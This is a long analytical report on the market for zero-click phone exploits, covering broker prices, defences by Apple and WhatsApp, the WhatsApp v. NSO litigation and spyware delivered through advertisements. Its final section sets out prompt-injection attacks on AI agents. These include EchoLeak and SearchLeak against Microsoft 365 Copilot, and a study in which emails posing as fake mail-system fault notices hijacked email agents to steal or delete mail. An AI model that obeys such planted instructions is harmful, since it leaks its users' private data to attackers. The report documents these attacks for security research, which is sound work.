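A US court filing documents one sale of a zero-click phone exploit. The United Arab Emirates' hacking tool Karma stopped working when a fix removed the flaw it relied on. Marc Baier, one of the defendants in the case, then approached another American company for a replacement, and an Emirati company paid $1.3 million for it, according to Vice. This is apparently the same deal that MIT Technology Review traced to the American firm Accuvant. That investigation, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US cybersecurity company sold iPhone hacking tools to UAE spies* (2021), dates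 the payment to 2016 and places the flaw in iMessage. The amount is close to the $1.5 million that Zerodium was offering for a zero-click iPhone chain until January 2019, so in this case at least, a public price list would have given a fair idea of the real price.

Leaked documents that TechCrunch obtained show a similar pattern for WhatsApp. Bitdefender's *A WhatsApp Zero-Day Can Fetch up to $8 Million, Leaked Documents Say* reports that one company was asking about $1.7 million for a zero-click exploit that ran code in the app. Zerodium publicly offered $1.5 million for WhatsApp exploits in 2019. The same Bitdefender report says that, as of 2021, exploits that could read a target's WhatsApp messages on Android were priced at $1.7 million to $8 million. These are asking prices, and the reports do not establish that anyone paid them.

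Peter Williams's case is better documented but harder to compare. Williams was general manager of Trenchant, which develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. He stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker, which ForkLog's *The zero-day market* identifies as Operation Zero. The US Department of Justice says his contracts were worth up to $4 million and he received $1.3 million. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) puts the value of the stolen secrets at $35 million.

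Williams thus received about a third of what his contracts allowed. This fits the TechCrunch source's prediction of partial payments but doesn't confirm it, because the $1.3 million was for "the specific exploits he provided" and he may not have delivered everything he had promised. His average of $162,500 per component is also a poor measure of what a chain costs. *Confirmed Historical Prices* notes that the $20 million offer is more than a hundred times larger, but that compares a whole chain with one part of one. Williams was also selling stolen goods, so he had little power to bargain and no one to complain to if he was underpaid.

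Older leaks show some of the bargaining. In 2015 someone published the internal emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites an analysis of the emails by the researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich, which reports that Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000 and $95,000 for a Windows exploit listed at $150,000. It also bought exploits for Adobe's Flash software in monthly instalments, which limits a buyer's loss if the flaw is fixed early. Tsyrklevich told Krebs on Security (2016) that people should take price comparisons between different exploits "with a grain of salt".

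None of these sales can be matched with a one-click sale for the same phone in the same year, so the only evidence for the size of the premium is brokers' offers. The ratio between two offers on one list is probably more trustworthy than either figure, because a broker that inflates its rates for publicity has reason to inflate both. It could still inflate the zero-click rate more, since that rate makes the news.

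### What the missing click is worth to a buyer

Someone who intends to use an exploit can estimate the most it is worth paying for it:

maximum price = n × p × v − running costs

Here n is the number of targets the buyer can attack before anyone discovers the exploit, p is the chance that an attack on one target succeeds, and v is the value of a success to the buyer. Running costs include the servers that deliver the attack and the staff who adapt the exploit to new versions of the phone's software.

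Suppose a security agency expects to attack 50 phones before the exploit is discovered and values each infection at $200,000. The exploit works on 80% of the phones it reaches. If it needs no click, p, the chance of infecting each targeted phone, is 0.8, and the exploit is worth 50 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $8 million, before running costs. If targets have to open a link and 30% do, p falls to 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and the exploit is worth $2.4 million.

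The zero-click exploit is then worth 3.3 times as much as the one that needs a click. This ratio is 1 divided by 0.3, the chance that a target clicks. The agency's 50 targets, its $200,000 and the 80% success rate don't affect the ratio, because they are the same in both cases and cancel out.

If the buyer's side alone determined prices, the ratio of zero-click to one-click prices would imply what share of targets buyers expect to open a link. Crowdfense's current iPhone ratio of 2 would imply half, Zerodium's iMessage ratio of 3 would imply a third, and Crowdfense's 2019 iPhone ratio of 1.2 would imply 83%. A carefully researched lure may do very well, like the 2017 message that told Santiago Aguirre the police had arrested his brother. But it is hard to believe that buyers expected 83% of targets to click in 2019 and only 50% five years later.

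An attacker whose first message fails can also send another, as in the series sent to the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido. If each message has a 30% chance of working and the agency sends three, the chance that a target opens at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The one-click exploit is then worth nearly $5.3 million, and the ratio drops to 1.5, which matches several of the lists. The true effect would be smaller, because a target who distrusts the first message will probably distrust the next two.

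Running costs raise the ratio again. If the agency has to spend $1 million on servers and staff with either exploit, it should pay at most $7 million for the zero-click exploit and $1.4 million for the other, a ratio of 5.

The simple model also ignores that some targets are more valuable than others and some are less likely to click. A defence minister with a security team is worth more to a spy than a student and is less likely to open a strange link. Suppose ten of the fifty targets are worth $600,000 each and have a 10% chance of clicking, while the other forty are worth $100,000 each and have a 35% chance. The averages are still $200,000 and 30%, and the zero-click exploit is still worth $8 million. The one-click exploit is now worth only $1.6 million, because it mostly succeeds against the less valuable targets.

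### How secrecy multiplies the difference

Another disadvantage of a link, which affects n, is that the target can see the message and report it. Victims are less likely to notice a zero-click attack, and Vice gives this as a reason why buyers particularly want such exploits. The main risk of a report comes from people who refuse to click, who are 70% of the targets in the agency's case. Each of them still has the suspicious message, because there is no infection on the phone to hide it.

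If each attack with a zero-click exploit has a 2% chance of exposing it, the agency can expect to make about 50 attacks before that happens. If a one-click exploit's visible messages double the risk to 4%, the agency can expect about 25. The one-click exploit is then worth 25 × 0.24 × $200,000, or $1.2 million, and the zero-click exploit is worth 6.7 times as much, up from 3.3. Sending each target three messages makes the one-click exploit more attractive, but it would also increase the risk of exposure and cancel some of the gain.

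Secrecy explains most of the difference between what brokers and defenders pay. Once Apple releases a fix for a reported flaw, an exploit that relies on it has few targets left. TrendAI, whose Zero Day Initiative buys flaws in order to have them fixed, compares its own competition prizes with offers from the broker Crowdfense. A full chain for a phone earned $150,000 to $250,000 in the competition, and Crowdfense offers roughly 20 to 40 times as much. TrendAI says a broker pays for an exploit that "remains secret and weaponizable". Part of the gap also reflects what researchers get besides money when they choose the smaller sum, which is public credit and the assurance that nobody will use their work to spy on people.

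A zero-click exploit usually has to pass through the servers of the company whose app it attacks, and the company may detect it there, as WhatsApp did in 2019. The buyer then loses every remaining use of the exploit at once and has to pay for another, as the Emirati company did for Karma.

### Why scarcity raises the price as well

The model gives only the most a buyer should pay. A seller will want at least the cost of the work, or the best offer from another buyer, and the price can settle anywhere between that amount and the buyer's maximum. Where it settles depends largely on how many people are selling.

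The one-click exploit is worth $2.4 million to the agency, and the zero-click exploit is worth $8 million. If five teams can each deliver a one-click chain at a cost of $1 million, they will undercut each other until the price is not much above $1 million. If only one team has a zero-click chain, it can ask for almost $8 million. The price ratio is then close to 8, although the zero-click exploit is only 3.3 times as useful. Suppose instead that several teams can build a zero-click chain for $3 million and only one team has a one-click chain. The prices might then be $3 million and $2.4 million, a ratio of 1.25, even though the targets and their willingness to click are the same.

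Zerodium's changes in 2019 are the best evidence that this happens in practice. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, told ZDNet that researchers worldwide had been developing and selling more iPhone exploits, mostly for Safari and iMessage, and that the market was so full of them that Zerodium had begun to turn some away. The one-click rates it cut were for these same products. If the ratio depended only on what exploits are worth to buyers, the iPhone ratio's rise from 1.3 to 2 in eight months would mean that the expected chance of a click had fallen from 75% to 50%, and nobody reported such a change in behavior. A glut of one-click exploits explains the new ratio much better.

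The timing of the cut surprised some observers because Google's researchers had just exposed a campaign that used malicious websites and several zero-days to hack iPhones on a large scale. Dean Pierce, a security researcher quoted in The Daily Swig, expected the loss of so many zero-days to raise prices for iPhone exploits. The cut suggests that researchers had plenty of others to sell.

Demand affected offers in 2019 too. Bekrar told ZDNet that March that Zerodium raises its offers for particular exploits when customers ask for them. The higher zero-click rate for WhatsApp may well reflect such requests, and Paganini attributes it to growing demand. But a broker would also raise its offer if fewer researchers could supply the exploit, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether demand or scarcity explains the higher rate.

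Zero-click exploits are scarce for good technical reasons. An attack through a web page can use the browser's JavaScript, but for FORCEDENTRY, NSO had to build a computer out of drawing commands. A web page can also run code to identify its target before attacking, whereas NSO's later BLASTPASS exploit seemed to work only on a narrow range of iOS versions. Bekrar said that full chains for Android had become very hard and slow to develop, and that zero-click ones were even harder.

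Defences also make exploits more expensive to develop. Apple estimates that the chains used in mercenary spyware cost millions of dollars to develop, and says its recent protections make them drastically more expensive. Apple has an interest in saying so, but the brokers' price lists are consistent with the claim. TechCrunch likewise attributes the general rise in zero-day prices to apps and phones becoming harder to hack. A defence that makes zero-click exploits scarcer raises both their price and the ratio, even if the exploits are no more useful than before.

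Sellers seem to get only a small part of what an exploit is worth to the people who use it. If the exploit behind the 2019 WhatsApp calls had sold for Zerodium's price of $1.5 million and worked on 80% of the roughly 1,400 phones targeted, it would have cost about $1,340 per infection. NSO charged its customers far more. A 2016 price list, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* traces to the New York Times, set a $500,000 installation fee, plus $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones and $800,000 for another hundred, or $8,000 each. The comparison is rough, because NSO had other costs and the list was three years old by the time of the attack, but it suggests that what buyers could afford was not the main limit on exploit prices.

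### Attacks that need no click and cost little

Some zero-click attacks earn smaller rewards. Apple offers up to $1 million for an attack over a phone's radio connections by someone nearby, even though the owner may not have to do anything. This is half its rate for a remote zero-click attack and the same as its rate for a one-click attack. Apple has never observed a purely wireless zero-click attack in real use. An attacker who has to stand near every victim can reach fewer of them, and in the model a smaller n can cancel the whole benefit of a higher p.

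On desktop computers, Crowdfense reverses the usual order and offers less for a zero-click chain. It offers $1 million for one against Windows and $1.5 million for a chain that enters through the Chrome browser, which requires the victim to visit a web page. On its last known list, Zerodium offered $1 million for the Windows chain and $500,000 for the Chrome chain. The Windows offer is the same on both lists, so the reversal comes from the higher offer for Chrome, which has become a much harder target or a much more popular one.

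Firewalls and routers are the clearest exception. They process traffic from strangers all day with nobody watching, so an attacker who finds a flaw in that processing doesn't need anyone to click. Yet Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet device, a seventieth of its top rate for an iPhone exploit. TrendAI considers such exploits underpriced for the access they give, which makes them attractive to state hackers with limited budgets, and it points to campaigns that used a single exploit against hundreds of victims.

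A plausible reason is that usable flaws in these products turn up often. Attackers ran four major campaigns within 18 months against one of them, Ivanti's Connect Secure, which companies and governments use to give staff remote access to their networks. With flaws that frequent, a buyer who misses one can wait for the next, so sellers can't charge extra for an exploit that needs no click.

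## What did attackers do when zero-click attacks on phones became harder?

Attackers kept building zero-click exploits and sending links, and some also delivered spyware through infected websites and advertisements. Apple and WhatsApp have added defences since 2020, and WhatsApp won a lawsuit against NSO. These measures blocked particular attacks and made new ones more expensive. It is harder to show that the measures pushed attackers towards cheaper methods, because many attackers were already using those.

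### How Apple changed the iPhone

Apple introduced BlastDoor with iOS 14 in September 2020. BlastDoor is a separate process that took over most of the work of unpacking incoming iMessages. It passes a checked, simplified version of each message to the rest of the phone and has almost no access to the phone's files or network. Apple wrote much of it in Swift, a language designed to stop programs from writing past the end of a buffer. iOS also waits longer after each crash before restarting the process, which slows down attackers who need several crashes to work out how the memory is arranged.

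The iMessage exploit that NSO's customers used in the summer of 2020 did not seem to work on iOS 14, according to Citizen Lab. The customers had FORCEDENTRY by February 2021 at the latest, which attacked image code that Apple had left outside BlastDoor. Owners who updated their phones gained at most about five months of protection. Apple later reduced the number of image formats this code accepted and, in iOS 15, moved the decoding of GIFs into BlastDoor.

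In 2022 Apple added Lockdown Mode, which owners can switch on to disable features that attackers have used. It blocks most types of message attachment, removes link previews, and blocks FaceTime calls and invitations from strangers. It also turns off Safari's just-in-time compiler, which turns a web page's JavaScript into fast machine code and has been a frequent source of flaws. The Hacker News' *Intellexa Leaks Reveal Zero-Days and Ads-Based Vector for Predator Spyware Delivery* (2025) links Intellexa to an exploit chain that used one of these flaws against targets in Egypt in 2023.

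There is some independent evidence that Lockdown Mode works. In 2023, Citizen Lab reported that phones with the mode on had shown warnings when NSO's customers attacked them through HomeKit, and that it had not seen the attack succeed on any phone with the mode on. It also believed that the mode blocked BLASTPASS, and Apple confirmed this. But the evidence covers only a few phones and attacks, and people who use the mode give up features that most people want to keep.

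Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, tries to prevent attackers from exploiting the memory errors that remain in software. The processor gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program's reference to that block must carry the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of one block into the next produces a mismatch, and the phone shuts the program down. The phone also changes a block's tag when a program releases the block, which catches code that keeps using released memory. These use-after-free errors account for six of the 15 zero-days that Google has linked to Intellexa, most of them in Android or Chrome.

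This protection would probably have stopped both FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS, since each wrote past the end of a buffer. The main evidence that it works comes from Apple, which says its researchers tried to rebuild earlier exploit chains against it and failed, even when they substituted new flaws. iPhones made before September 2025 lack the necessary hardware, and tags don't stop attacks that exploit logic errors, such as the one Graphite used.

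Attackers were still using zero-click exploits in the summer of 2025, five years after BlastDoor. One attack that summer combined both kinds of flaw. According to Aviatrix, a security company, the first was a gap in how WhatsApp synchronised linked devices, which let an attacker make a device process content from any web address without the owner doing anything. The second was a memory error in Apple's image code. Memory tags might have stopped the second step, but not the first, which relied on a missing permission check.

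### WhatsApp's strict account settings

WhatsApp followed Apple's approach in early 2026 with strict account settings, also an optional mode for people who think a sophisticated attacker may target them. The Indian Express reports that the mode locks the account to more private settings, turns off link previews, limits chats with people outside the user's contacts and blocks large volumes of messages from unknown accounts. WhatsApp says it also blocks attachments from unknown senders, which would make an attack like Paragon's malicious PDF harder to deliver. Users can change the setting only on their main device, so someone who gets into a linked computer can't switch it off from there.

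The weakness of these settings is that people have to know they are at risk. Rade Bajić, the Serbian prosecutor, did not understand Apple's warning until he heard others describe theirs. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, recommended the settings to likely targets in a June 2026 post about NSO, but did not say how many attacks they have stopped.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp also put legal pressure on NSO by suing it in 2019. In late 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the federal court in Northern California found NSO liable under US and Californian computer crime laws and for breach of contract. A jury then decided the damages, the only question left, on 6 May 2025 (Villegas Bravo, 2025, *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*).

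According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025), the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, the full amount it had requested, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. On 17 October 2025, Hamilton, the trial judge, cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471.

The jury's punitive award was more than 376 times the compensation. Under the precedents Judge Hamilton applied, a ratio above nine requires "particularly egregious" conduct. She decided that courts had seen too few cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era for her to describe NSO's conduct that way. She allowed a ratio of nine because NSO had acted repeatedly and covertly and had designed around WhatsApp's fixes. *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports a final judgment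 of $4,447,190, which is less than Crowdfense offers for a single zero-click iPhone chain.

The permanent injunction was potentially a greater threat to NSO. Hamilton banned NSO from reverse engineering WhatsApp's code and creating new WhatsApp accounts, and required it to delete the code it had. NSO had argued that the injunction WhatsApp wanted would "force NSO out of business", but Hamilton narrowed that proposal. She limited it to WhatsApp because the evidence had not covered Meta's other services, and excluded NSO's foreign government customers, who were not parties to the case. The injunction therefore did not protect iMessage, through which someone infected the Serbian student's phone that winter.

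The case also produced unusually direct evidence of how a spyware company reacts to a fix. WhatsApp's lawyers told the court that NSO had used three methods of getting in and had come back each time WhatsApp stopped one, even after the lawsuit began. Hamilton also found that NSO had repeatedly redesigned its software to avoid detection and get around fixes. NSO's head of research, Tamir Gazneli, answered "this is our business" when asked whether the company still put effort into circumventing WhatsApp's security.

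NSO has appealed against the rulings on liability, the injunction and damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In December 2025, Judge Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

### NSO-linked links on WhatsApp in 2026

Meta announced in June 2026 that it had disrupted a new campaign linked to NSO. The attackers sent WhatsApp users links to outside websites, much as in earlier one-click Pegasus campaigns. Meta also said it had removed test accounts and groups that NSO had created on WhatsApp. It asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of the injunction.

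The campaign targeted fewer than ten people, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. One link imitated the news channel France 24. WhatsApp learned of the campaign from targets who reported the messages, and said it had stepped in before anyone's device was compromised.

Hamilton rejected the contempt request on 16 October. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, explains that WhatsApp relied entirely on testimony from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new accounts with technical and behavioural signs that Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them because they would help spyware companies hide, and Hamilton ruled that what remained was not "clear and convincing evidence". Dreid (2026), in *NSO Avoids Contempt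 As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking*, reports that Hamilton also rejected the request because the injunction restricted NSO from making new accounts but did not clearly forbid it to use existing ones.

The ruling doesn't clear NSO, but the attribution still depends on methods that outsiders can't check. If Meta is right, the campaign fits what NSO told the court in 2025, that its software no longer used WhatsApp's servers to install itself. When an attacker sends a link, WhatsApp carries only a web address, and the exploit runs in the phone's browser, where WhatsApp can't inspect it or fix the flaw. But NSO's customers were using links before the injunction. They sent them to Santiago Aguirre in 2017 and to two Serbian journalists in February 2025, before the jury met.

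### Spyware delivered by advertisements

On 15 October 2026, Citizen Lab published what it calls the first public confirmation of zero-click mercenary spyware delivered through targeted advertisements, a technique it named AdFection. The advertisements came from Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business. The targets included staff at the broadcaster Al Jazeera.

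Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels* explains how it worked. When a web page or app has room for an ad, it auctions the space in less than a second. Bidders receive details of the device, including its IP address, location and advertising identifier, a number that identifies the phone across apps. The winning ad can contain code as well as a picture. Many of Discover-Tech's ads contained a small script that contacted the company's server as soon as the ad loaded.

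The server sent nothing back to most people, though the script still collected their cookies and IP addresses. Discover-Tech's customers could choose their victims by advertising identifier, cookie or IP address in a control panel called Controlium. When one of those people loaded the advertisement, the server returned code that made infection possible. The advertisement could load without appearing on the screen. Al Jazeera's network logs show contact first with Discover-Tech, then with a server that assessed the device, and finally with one that controlled the spyware.

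Clubic writes that attackers targeted at least 45 of Al Jazeera's devices in 2024 and 2025, while Cybernews' *Al Jazeera journalists targeted by spyware through online ads* says the devices were infected. Cadena 3's *Gobiernos utilizan anuncios online para hackear dispositivos con spyware de 'cero clic'* adds that they were Windows computers. Researchers recovered spyware from one of them and attributed it with high confidence to the company Candiru, now called Integrity Labs. The best-documented case is therefore an attack on computers rather than phones. Intellexa's Aladdin, which attacks phones, also selects targets by IP address or advertising identifier. CyberInsider reports that it has been active since at least 2024.

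An attacker who delivers an exploit through an advertisement still needs a flaw in the browser or app that displays the ad. But brokers offer less for an exploit chain that enters through the browser, because they assume someone has to click. If an advertisement can load the chain on the right person's device, the buyer gets the main benefit of a zero-click exploit without paying the higher price.

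The rest of the system costs money, however. Between March and June 2026, Discover-Tech's platform apparently won about 442 million auctions without recording any purchases or app installations. At an assumed $1 per thousand advertisements, that comes to $442,000, far less than the $3.5 million difference between Crowdfense's top offer for a zero-click iPhone chain and its offer for a one-click chain. But TechRadar's *Just when we thought targeted ads couldn't get any worse* reports that Candiru's spyware cost "several million dollars". Advertising may save a supplier money on exploits, and the supplier can spread the cost of the system among customers, but the attack is still expensive.

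The companies that run the advertising market can also shut a supplier out. Google and several others did so with Discover-Tech after seeing Citizen Lab's findings, but Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab says Discover-Tech had already used advertisements this way "for years", according to ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026). Google had listed Discover-Tech as a certified vendor until it cut the company off.

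### iPhone exploit kits that pass between groups

Web-based iPhone exploits have also spread to attackers who probably could not have built them. The chain used in Egypt in 2023 ran on a software framework called JSKit. The Hacker News reports that Google found the same exploit and framework planted on Mongolian government websites in an attack by Russian government hackers. Both groups may have bought from the same supplier. Google described JSKit as well maintained and able to attack a wide range of iOS versions.

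In March 2026, Google described two larger kits. Coruna contained 23 exploits for iOS 13 to 17.2.1. Google first saw parts of it used by a surveillance company's customer, then by suspected Russian spies against Ukrainians, and later by criminals in China seeking cryptocurrency. DarkSword attacked iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Commercial surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used it since at least November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. An unprotected phone only had to load an infected page to be compromised. Coruna stopped running if it detected Lockdown Mode, which is further evidence that the mode makes a phone a less attractive target.

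A kit loses most of its value to a government spy once Apple fixes the flaws it relies on, because a well-protected official is likely to install the update. It keeps some value for a thief, who can attack thousands of strangers and profit from the few with old software. The thief also doesn't have to pay to find the flaws. In the earlier price model, the thief has many more victims, each worth less.

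The spread of these kits is therefore weak evidence that defences pushed anyone away from zero-click attacks. The Chinese criminals had probably never owned a zero-click exploit, and a second-hand kit made iPhone attacks affordable to them for the first time.

### Phone exploits on criminal forums

Sellers on criminal forums ask far lower prices. On 13 April 2026, the security company Positive Technologies recorded an offer of a one-click exploit for iOS 18 to 18.7 at $50,000, in *Sale of a one‑click iOS exploit* (2026). On 25 May it recorded an offer of a supposed WhatsApp zero-day at $3,000, in *Sale of a WhatsApp 0-day Exploit* (2026). Both records repeat the seller's claims, and neither reports a test or a completed sale.

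The iPhone offer may involve working code, but probably not a zero-day. It included GHOSTBLADE, a data-stealing program that the DarkSword kit also installs, and covered nearly the same iOS versions as DarkSword. Apple had already fixed the flaws DarkSword exploits, and someone had published a version of the kit online in March. The seller may have been repackaging that version for people who didn't know it was free. Such an exploit would still work on phones without the update.

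The WhatsApp offer is much less believable. The seller claimed that the exploit worked on both phones and computers and that a victim only had to open a chat and view a message. WhatsApp runs on several operating systems with different protections, so a single exploit for all of them would be very unusual. In 2019, Zerodium offered $1.5 million for a zero-click WhatsApp exploit, 500 times the forum price. Positive Technologies notes that working exploits for software this popular usually start at several hundred thousand dollars. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* estimates that a reliable Chrome exploit that also escapes the browser's sandbox costs $100,000 to $300,000.

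These listings are poor evidence that phone exploits have become cheap. Someone with a real WhatsApp zero-day might avoid brokers for legal, political or practical reasons, but would hardly accept a fraction of 1% of its value. Advertising it on a forum would also warn WhatsApp to look for the flaw. A seller with no exploit has neither concern, and $3,000 is low enough to tempt a buyer who can't test the product first.

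### Were links always this common?

The apparent move towards one-click methods may only reflect investigators getting better at finding them. The history gives this explanation considerable support. Citizen Lab's *Predator in the Wires* (2023) describes links sent by SMS and WhatsApp to the Egyptian politician Ahmed Eltantawy between May and September 2023, after he announced that he would run for president. The attackers also used network injection, in which equipment on the network redirects a phone's web traffic to a malicious site. Citizen Lab also recounts that Amnesty International reported likely Predator links in replies to public posts on X that year. Intellexa's list of zero-days includes four in Chrome from 2021, so its reliance on browsers began before Lockdown Mode existed.

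According to The Conversation, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz had already reported that a company called Insanet had developed spyware delivered through advertisements and had the Israeli government's permission to sell it. The attacks on Al Jazeera began in 2024, before both Memory Integrity Enforcement and the injunction against NSO, so neither can have caused them.

One-click attacks are also easier to detect than zero-click ones, because targets can see the links and report them, as those in Jordan and Lebanon did. A larger number of known one-click attacks could therefore mean that attackers send more links, that more people recognise them, or that companies look harder for them. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often one supplier's customers used each method over several years, and only the supplier and its customers have those records.

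There is better evidence that individual attackers changed methods when a particular route closed. After iOS 14 stopped NSO's iMessage exploit, NSO replaced it with another zero-click exploit, and it kept finding new zero-click routes through WhatsApp. Higher broker offers and Apple's account both suggest that each replacement cost more, and the Serbian infections show that customers were still using zero-click exploits in the winter of 2025–26.

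Links, advertisements and zero-click messages are best seen as methods the same industry uses side by side. A customer has little reason to risk an expensive zero-click exploit on someone who will probably open a link about a relative's arrest, but may need one for a target who opens nothing from strangers. The known attacks are consistent with customers choosing the cheapest method likely to work on each target. Stronger defences change that choice by raising the price of some methods, but the public cases are too few and too unevenly detected to show by how much.

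## Which AI agents have been hijacked without a click?

Researchers have hijacked office assistants, email agents, shopping agents and coding agents using text that nobody clicked on. In most of these cases, someone had first asked the agent a question or given it a task. There are fewer hijacks of unattended agents, and public accounts of them are less detailed.

### EchoLeak: an email and an ordinary question

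Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's information. When someone asks about parental leave, for example, Copilot searches the mailbox, files and chats that person can open and adds the relevant passages to the language model's input. Anyone outside the company can put text in that mailbox by sending an email. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, used this to build the EchoLeak attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

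Aim Labs describes an attack that begins with one email to an employee. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections, but it missed this email, which looked like business correspondence. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot then retrieved it together with internal documents, and the model followed the attacker's instructions. It wrote the most sensitive information in its input into a web address and didn't mention the email in its answer, so the employee couldn't see where the instructions came from.

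The data would leave the company only if something contacted that address. In Aim Labs' first version, the employee had to click a link. The next version used an image, which a browser loads by itself, but Copilot's page accepted images only from approved sites. One approved site, part of Microsoft's SharePoint, would forward the request to the attacker's server only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker. The final version used a Microsoft Teams address that needed no invitation, and the data left as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

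The employee still had to ask a question, but the official record, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies the flaw as needing no user interaction. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the US National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5, which assumes that the harm stays within the vulnerable system and that the attacker can't alter any data. Under both scores, the employee's question counts as normal use.

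Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, according to Reddy and Gujral. The fix took about four months but then protected every customer at once, whereas iPhone owners have to install an update. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and nobody has reported malicious use. Outsiders can't check this because only Microsoft has the server records.

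Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, but Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks, injected text made a model put private data into a link, and the data leaked when someone clicked it. EchoLeak's main advance was that it leaked data without a click.

### SearchLeak: the same product, with a click

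A year later, another attack on Copilot required a click. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, describes a link to Copilot's search page at a genuine Microsoft address. The address ended in a search query, and Copilot followed any instructions in that query. An employee who clicked the link unknowingly told Copilot to find an email and write its subject line into the address of an image. Subject lines often contain login codes for other services.

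Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Microsoft's Bing, an approved site, which then contacted the attacker's server, as Teams had in EchoLeak. The EchoLeak fix had therefore left a similar route to the attacker open, much as Apple's BlastDoor had left the GIF code exposed to NSO.

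An attacker using EchoLeak has to wait for a question that brings up the malicious email, whereas one using SearchLeak supplies the question but has to persuade somebody to open a link. The victim may then notice Copilot running a search that nobody requested. The Next Web reports that Microsoft catalogued SearchLeak on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) lists lower numerical scores, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. The database gives EchoLeak the same score, even though SearchLeak requires a click. Microsoft has fixed both flaws.

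### Sixty-three email agents

EchoLeak and SearchLeak show what skilled researchers could do to one product. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested many email agents with the same type of attack, and has since been updated with newer models.

A simple injection contains instructions unrelated to the agent's task, such as forwarding private mail when the user has asked for a summary. Models often ignore such instructions. Wu and colleagues instead wrote emails that imitated technical notices from the mail system. Each notice reported a fault and gave steps for fixing it, which included the action the attacker wanted. An agent that accepted the notice carried out that action as part of the user's task.

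The first tests covered agents built with LangChain, LlamaIndex, Griptape and aiwaves-cn/agents, four software frameworks for connecting a model to tools. Each framework was tested with six models. The attacks were designed to steal private mail, send phishing emails to the victim's contacts, give the user a false answer, fill the mailbox with drafts, or delete mail. An attack counted as successful only if it had a visible result, such as the private email arriving in the attacker's account or at least ten new drafts appearing.

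The researchers made 20 attempts for each goal and model, using five emails on each of the four frameworks. Of the 480 attempts, 353 (73.5%) succeeded. Under the same conditions, four familiar kinds of injection succeeded in only 4.6% to 8.1% of attempts. TAP, an established method in which a program repeatedly revises an attack before using it, succeeded in 33.1%. The false fault was the most important part of the new attack. When the researchers removed it but kept the rest of the story, the success rate fell to 23.1%.

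They then tested 63 existing email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models. For safety, they used their own mailboxes, filled with invented private data, and tried only to steal mail. With Gmail as the email service, they ran every application on every model and recorded how many attempts the first successful hijack took. They eventually hijacked all 378 combinations. In a second set of tests, with GPT-5.2 and ten email services, they hijacked 492 combinations. Wu and colleagues report a total of 870, but this counts the 63 combinations with GPT-5.2 and Gmail twice.

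The 378 successes in the Gmail tests took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts worked. This shows how reliable a single email is, which the 100% success rate after repeated attempts does not. The table compares the 54% with the laboratory rate for the same goal. Its last column is calculated from Wu and colleagues' totals.

| Model | Laboratory attempts to steal mail that succeeded | Average attempts per application | Attempts on applications that succeeded |
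|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 2.40 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 2.11 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 1.92 | 52% |
| GLM-4.6 | 85% | 1.63 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 | 85% | 1.57 | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 1.41 | 71% |
| All six | 77% | 1.84 | 54% |

For every model, attempts succeeded less often on the applications than in the laboratory, partly because the applications that resisted longest account for more of the attempts. Even so, a 54% success rate is high enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. If each attempt had that chance independently of the others, at least one of three emails would succeed about 90% of the time.

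Of the 63 applications, 57 could send or delete mail without asking for approval. Wu and colleagues call these "fully automated", but they describe a victim who asks the agent to process mail, for example to summarise recent messages. Their results are therefore best read as attacks that need an ordinary request, although some of the products may also act without one. The other six applications require approval for sensitive operations, but the paper lists them among the successes too, which is hard to explain unless the testers gave approval.

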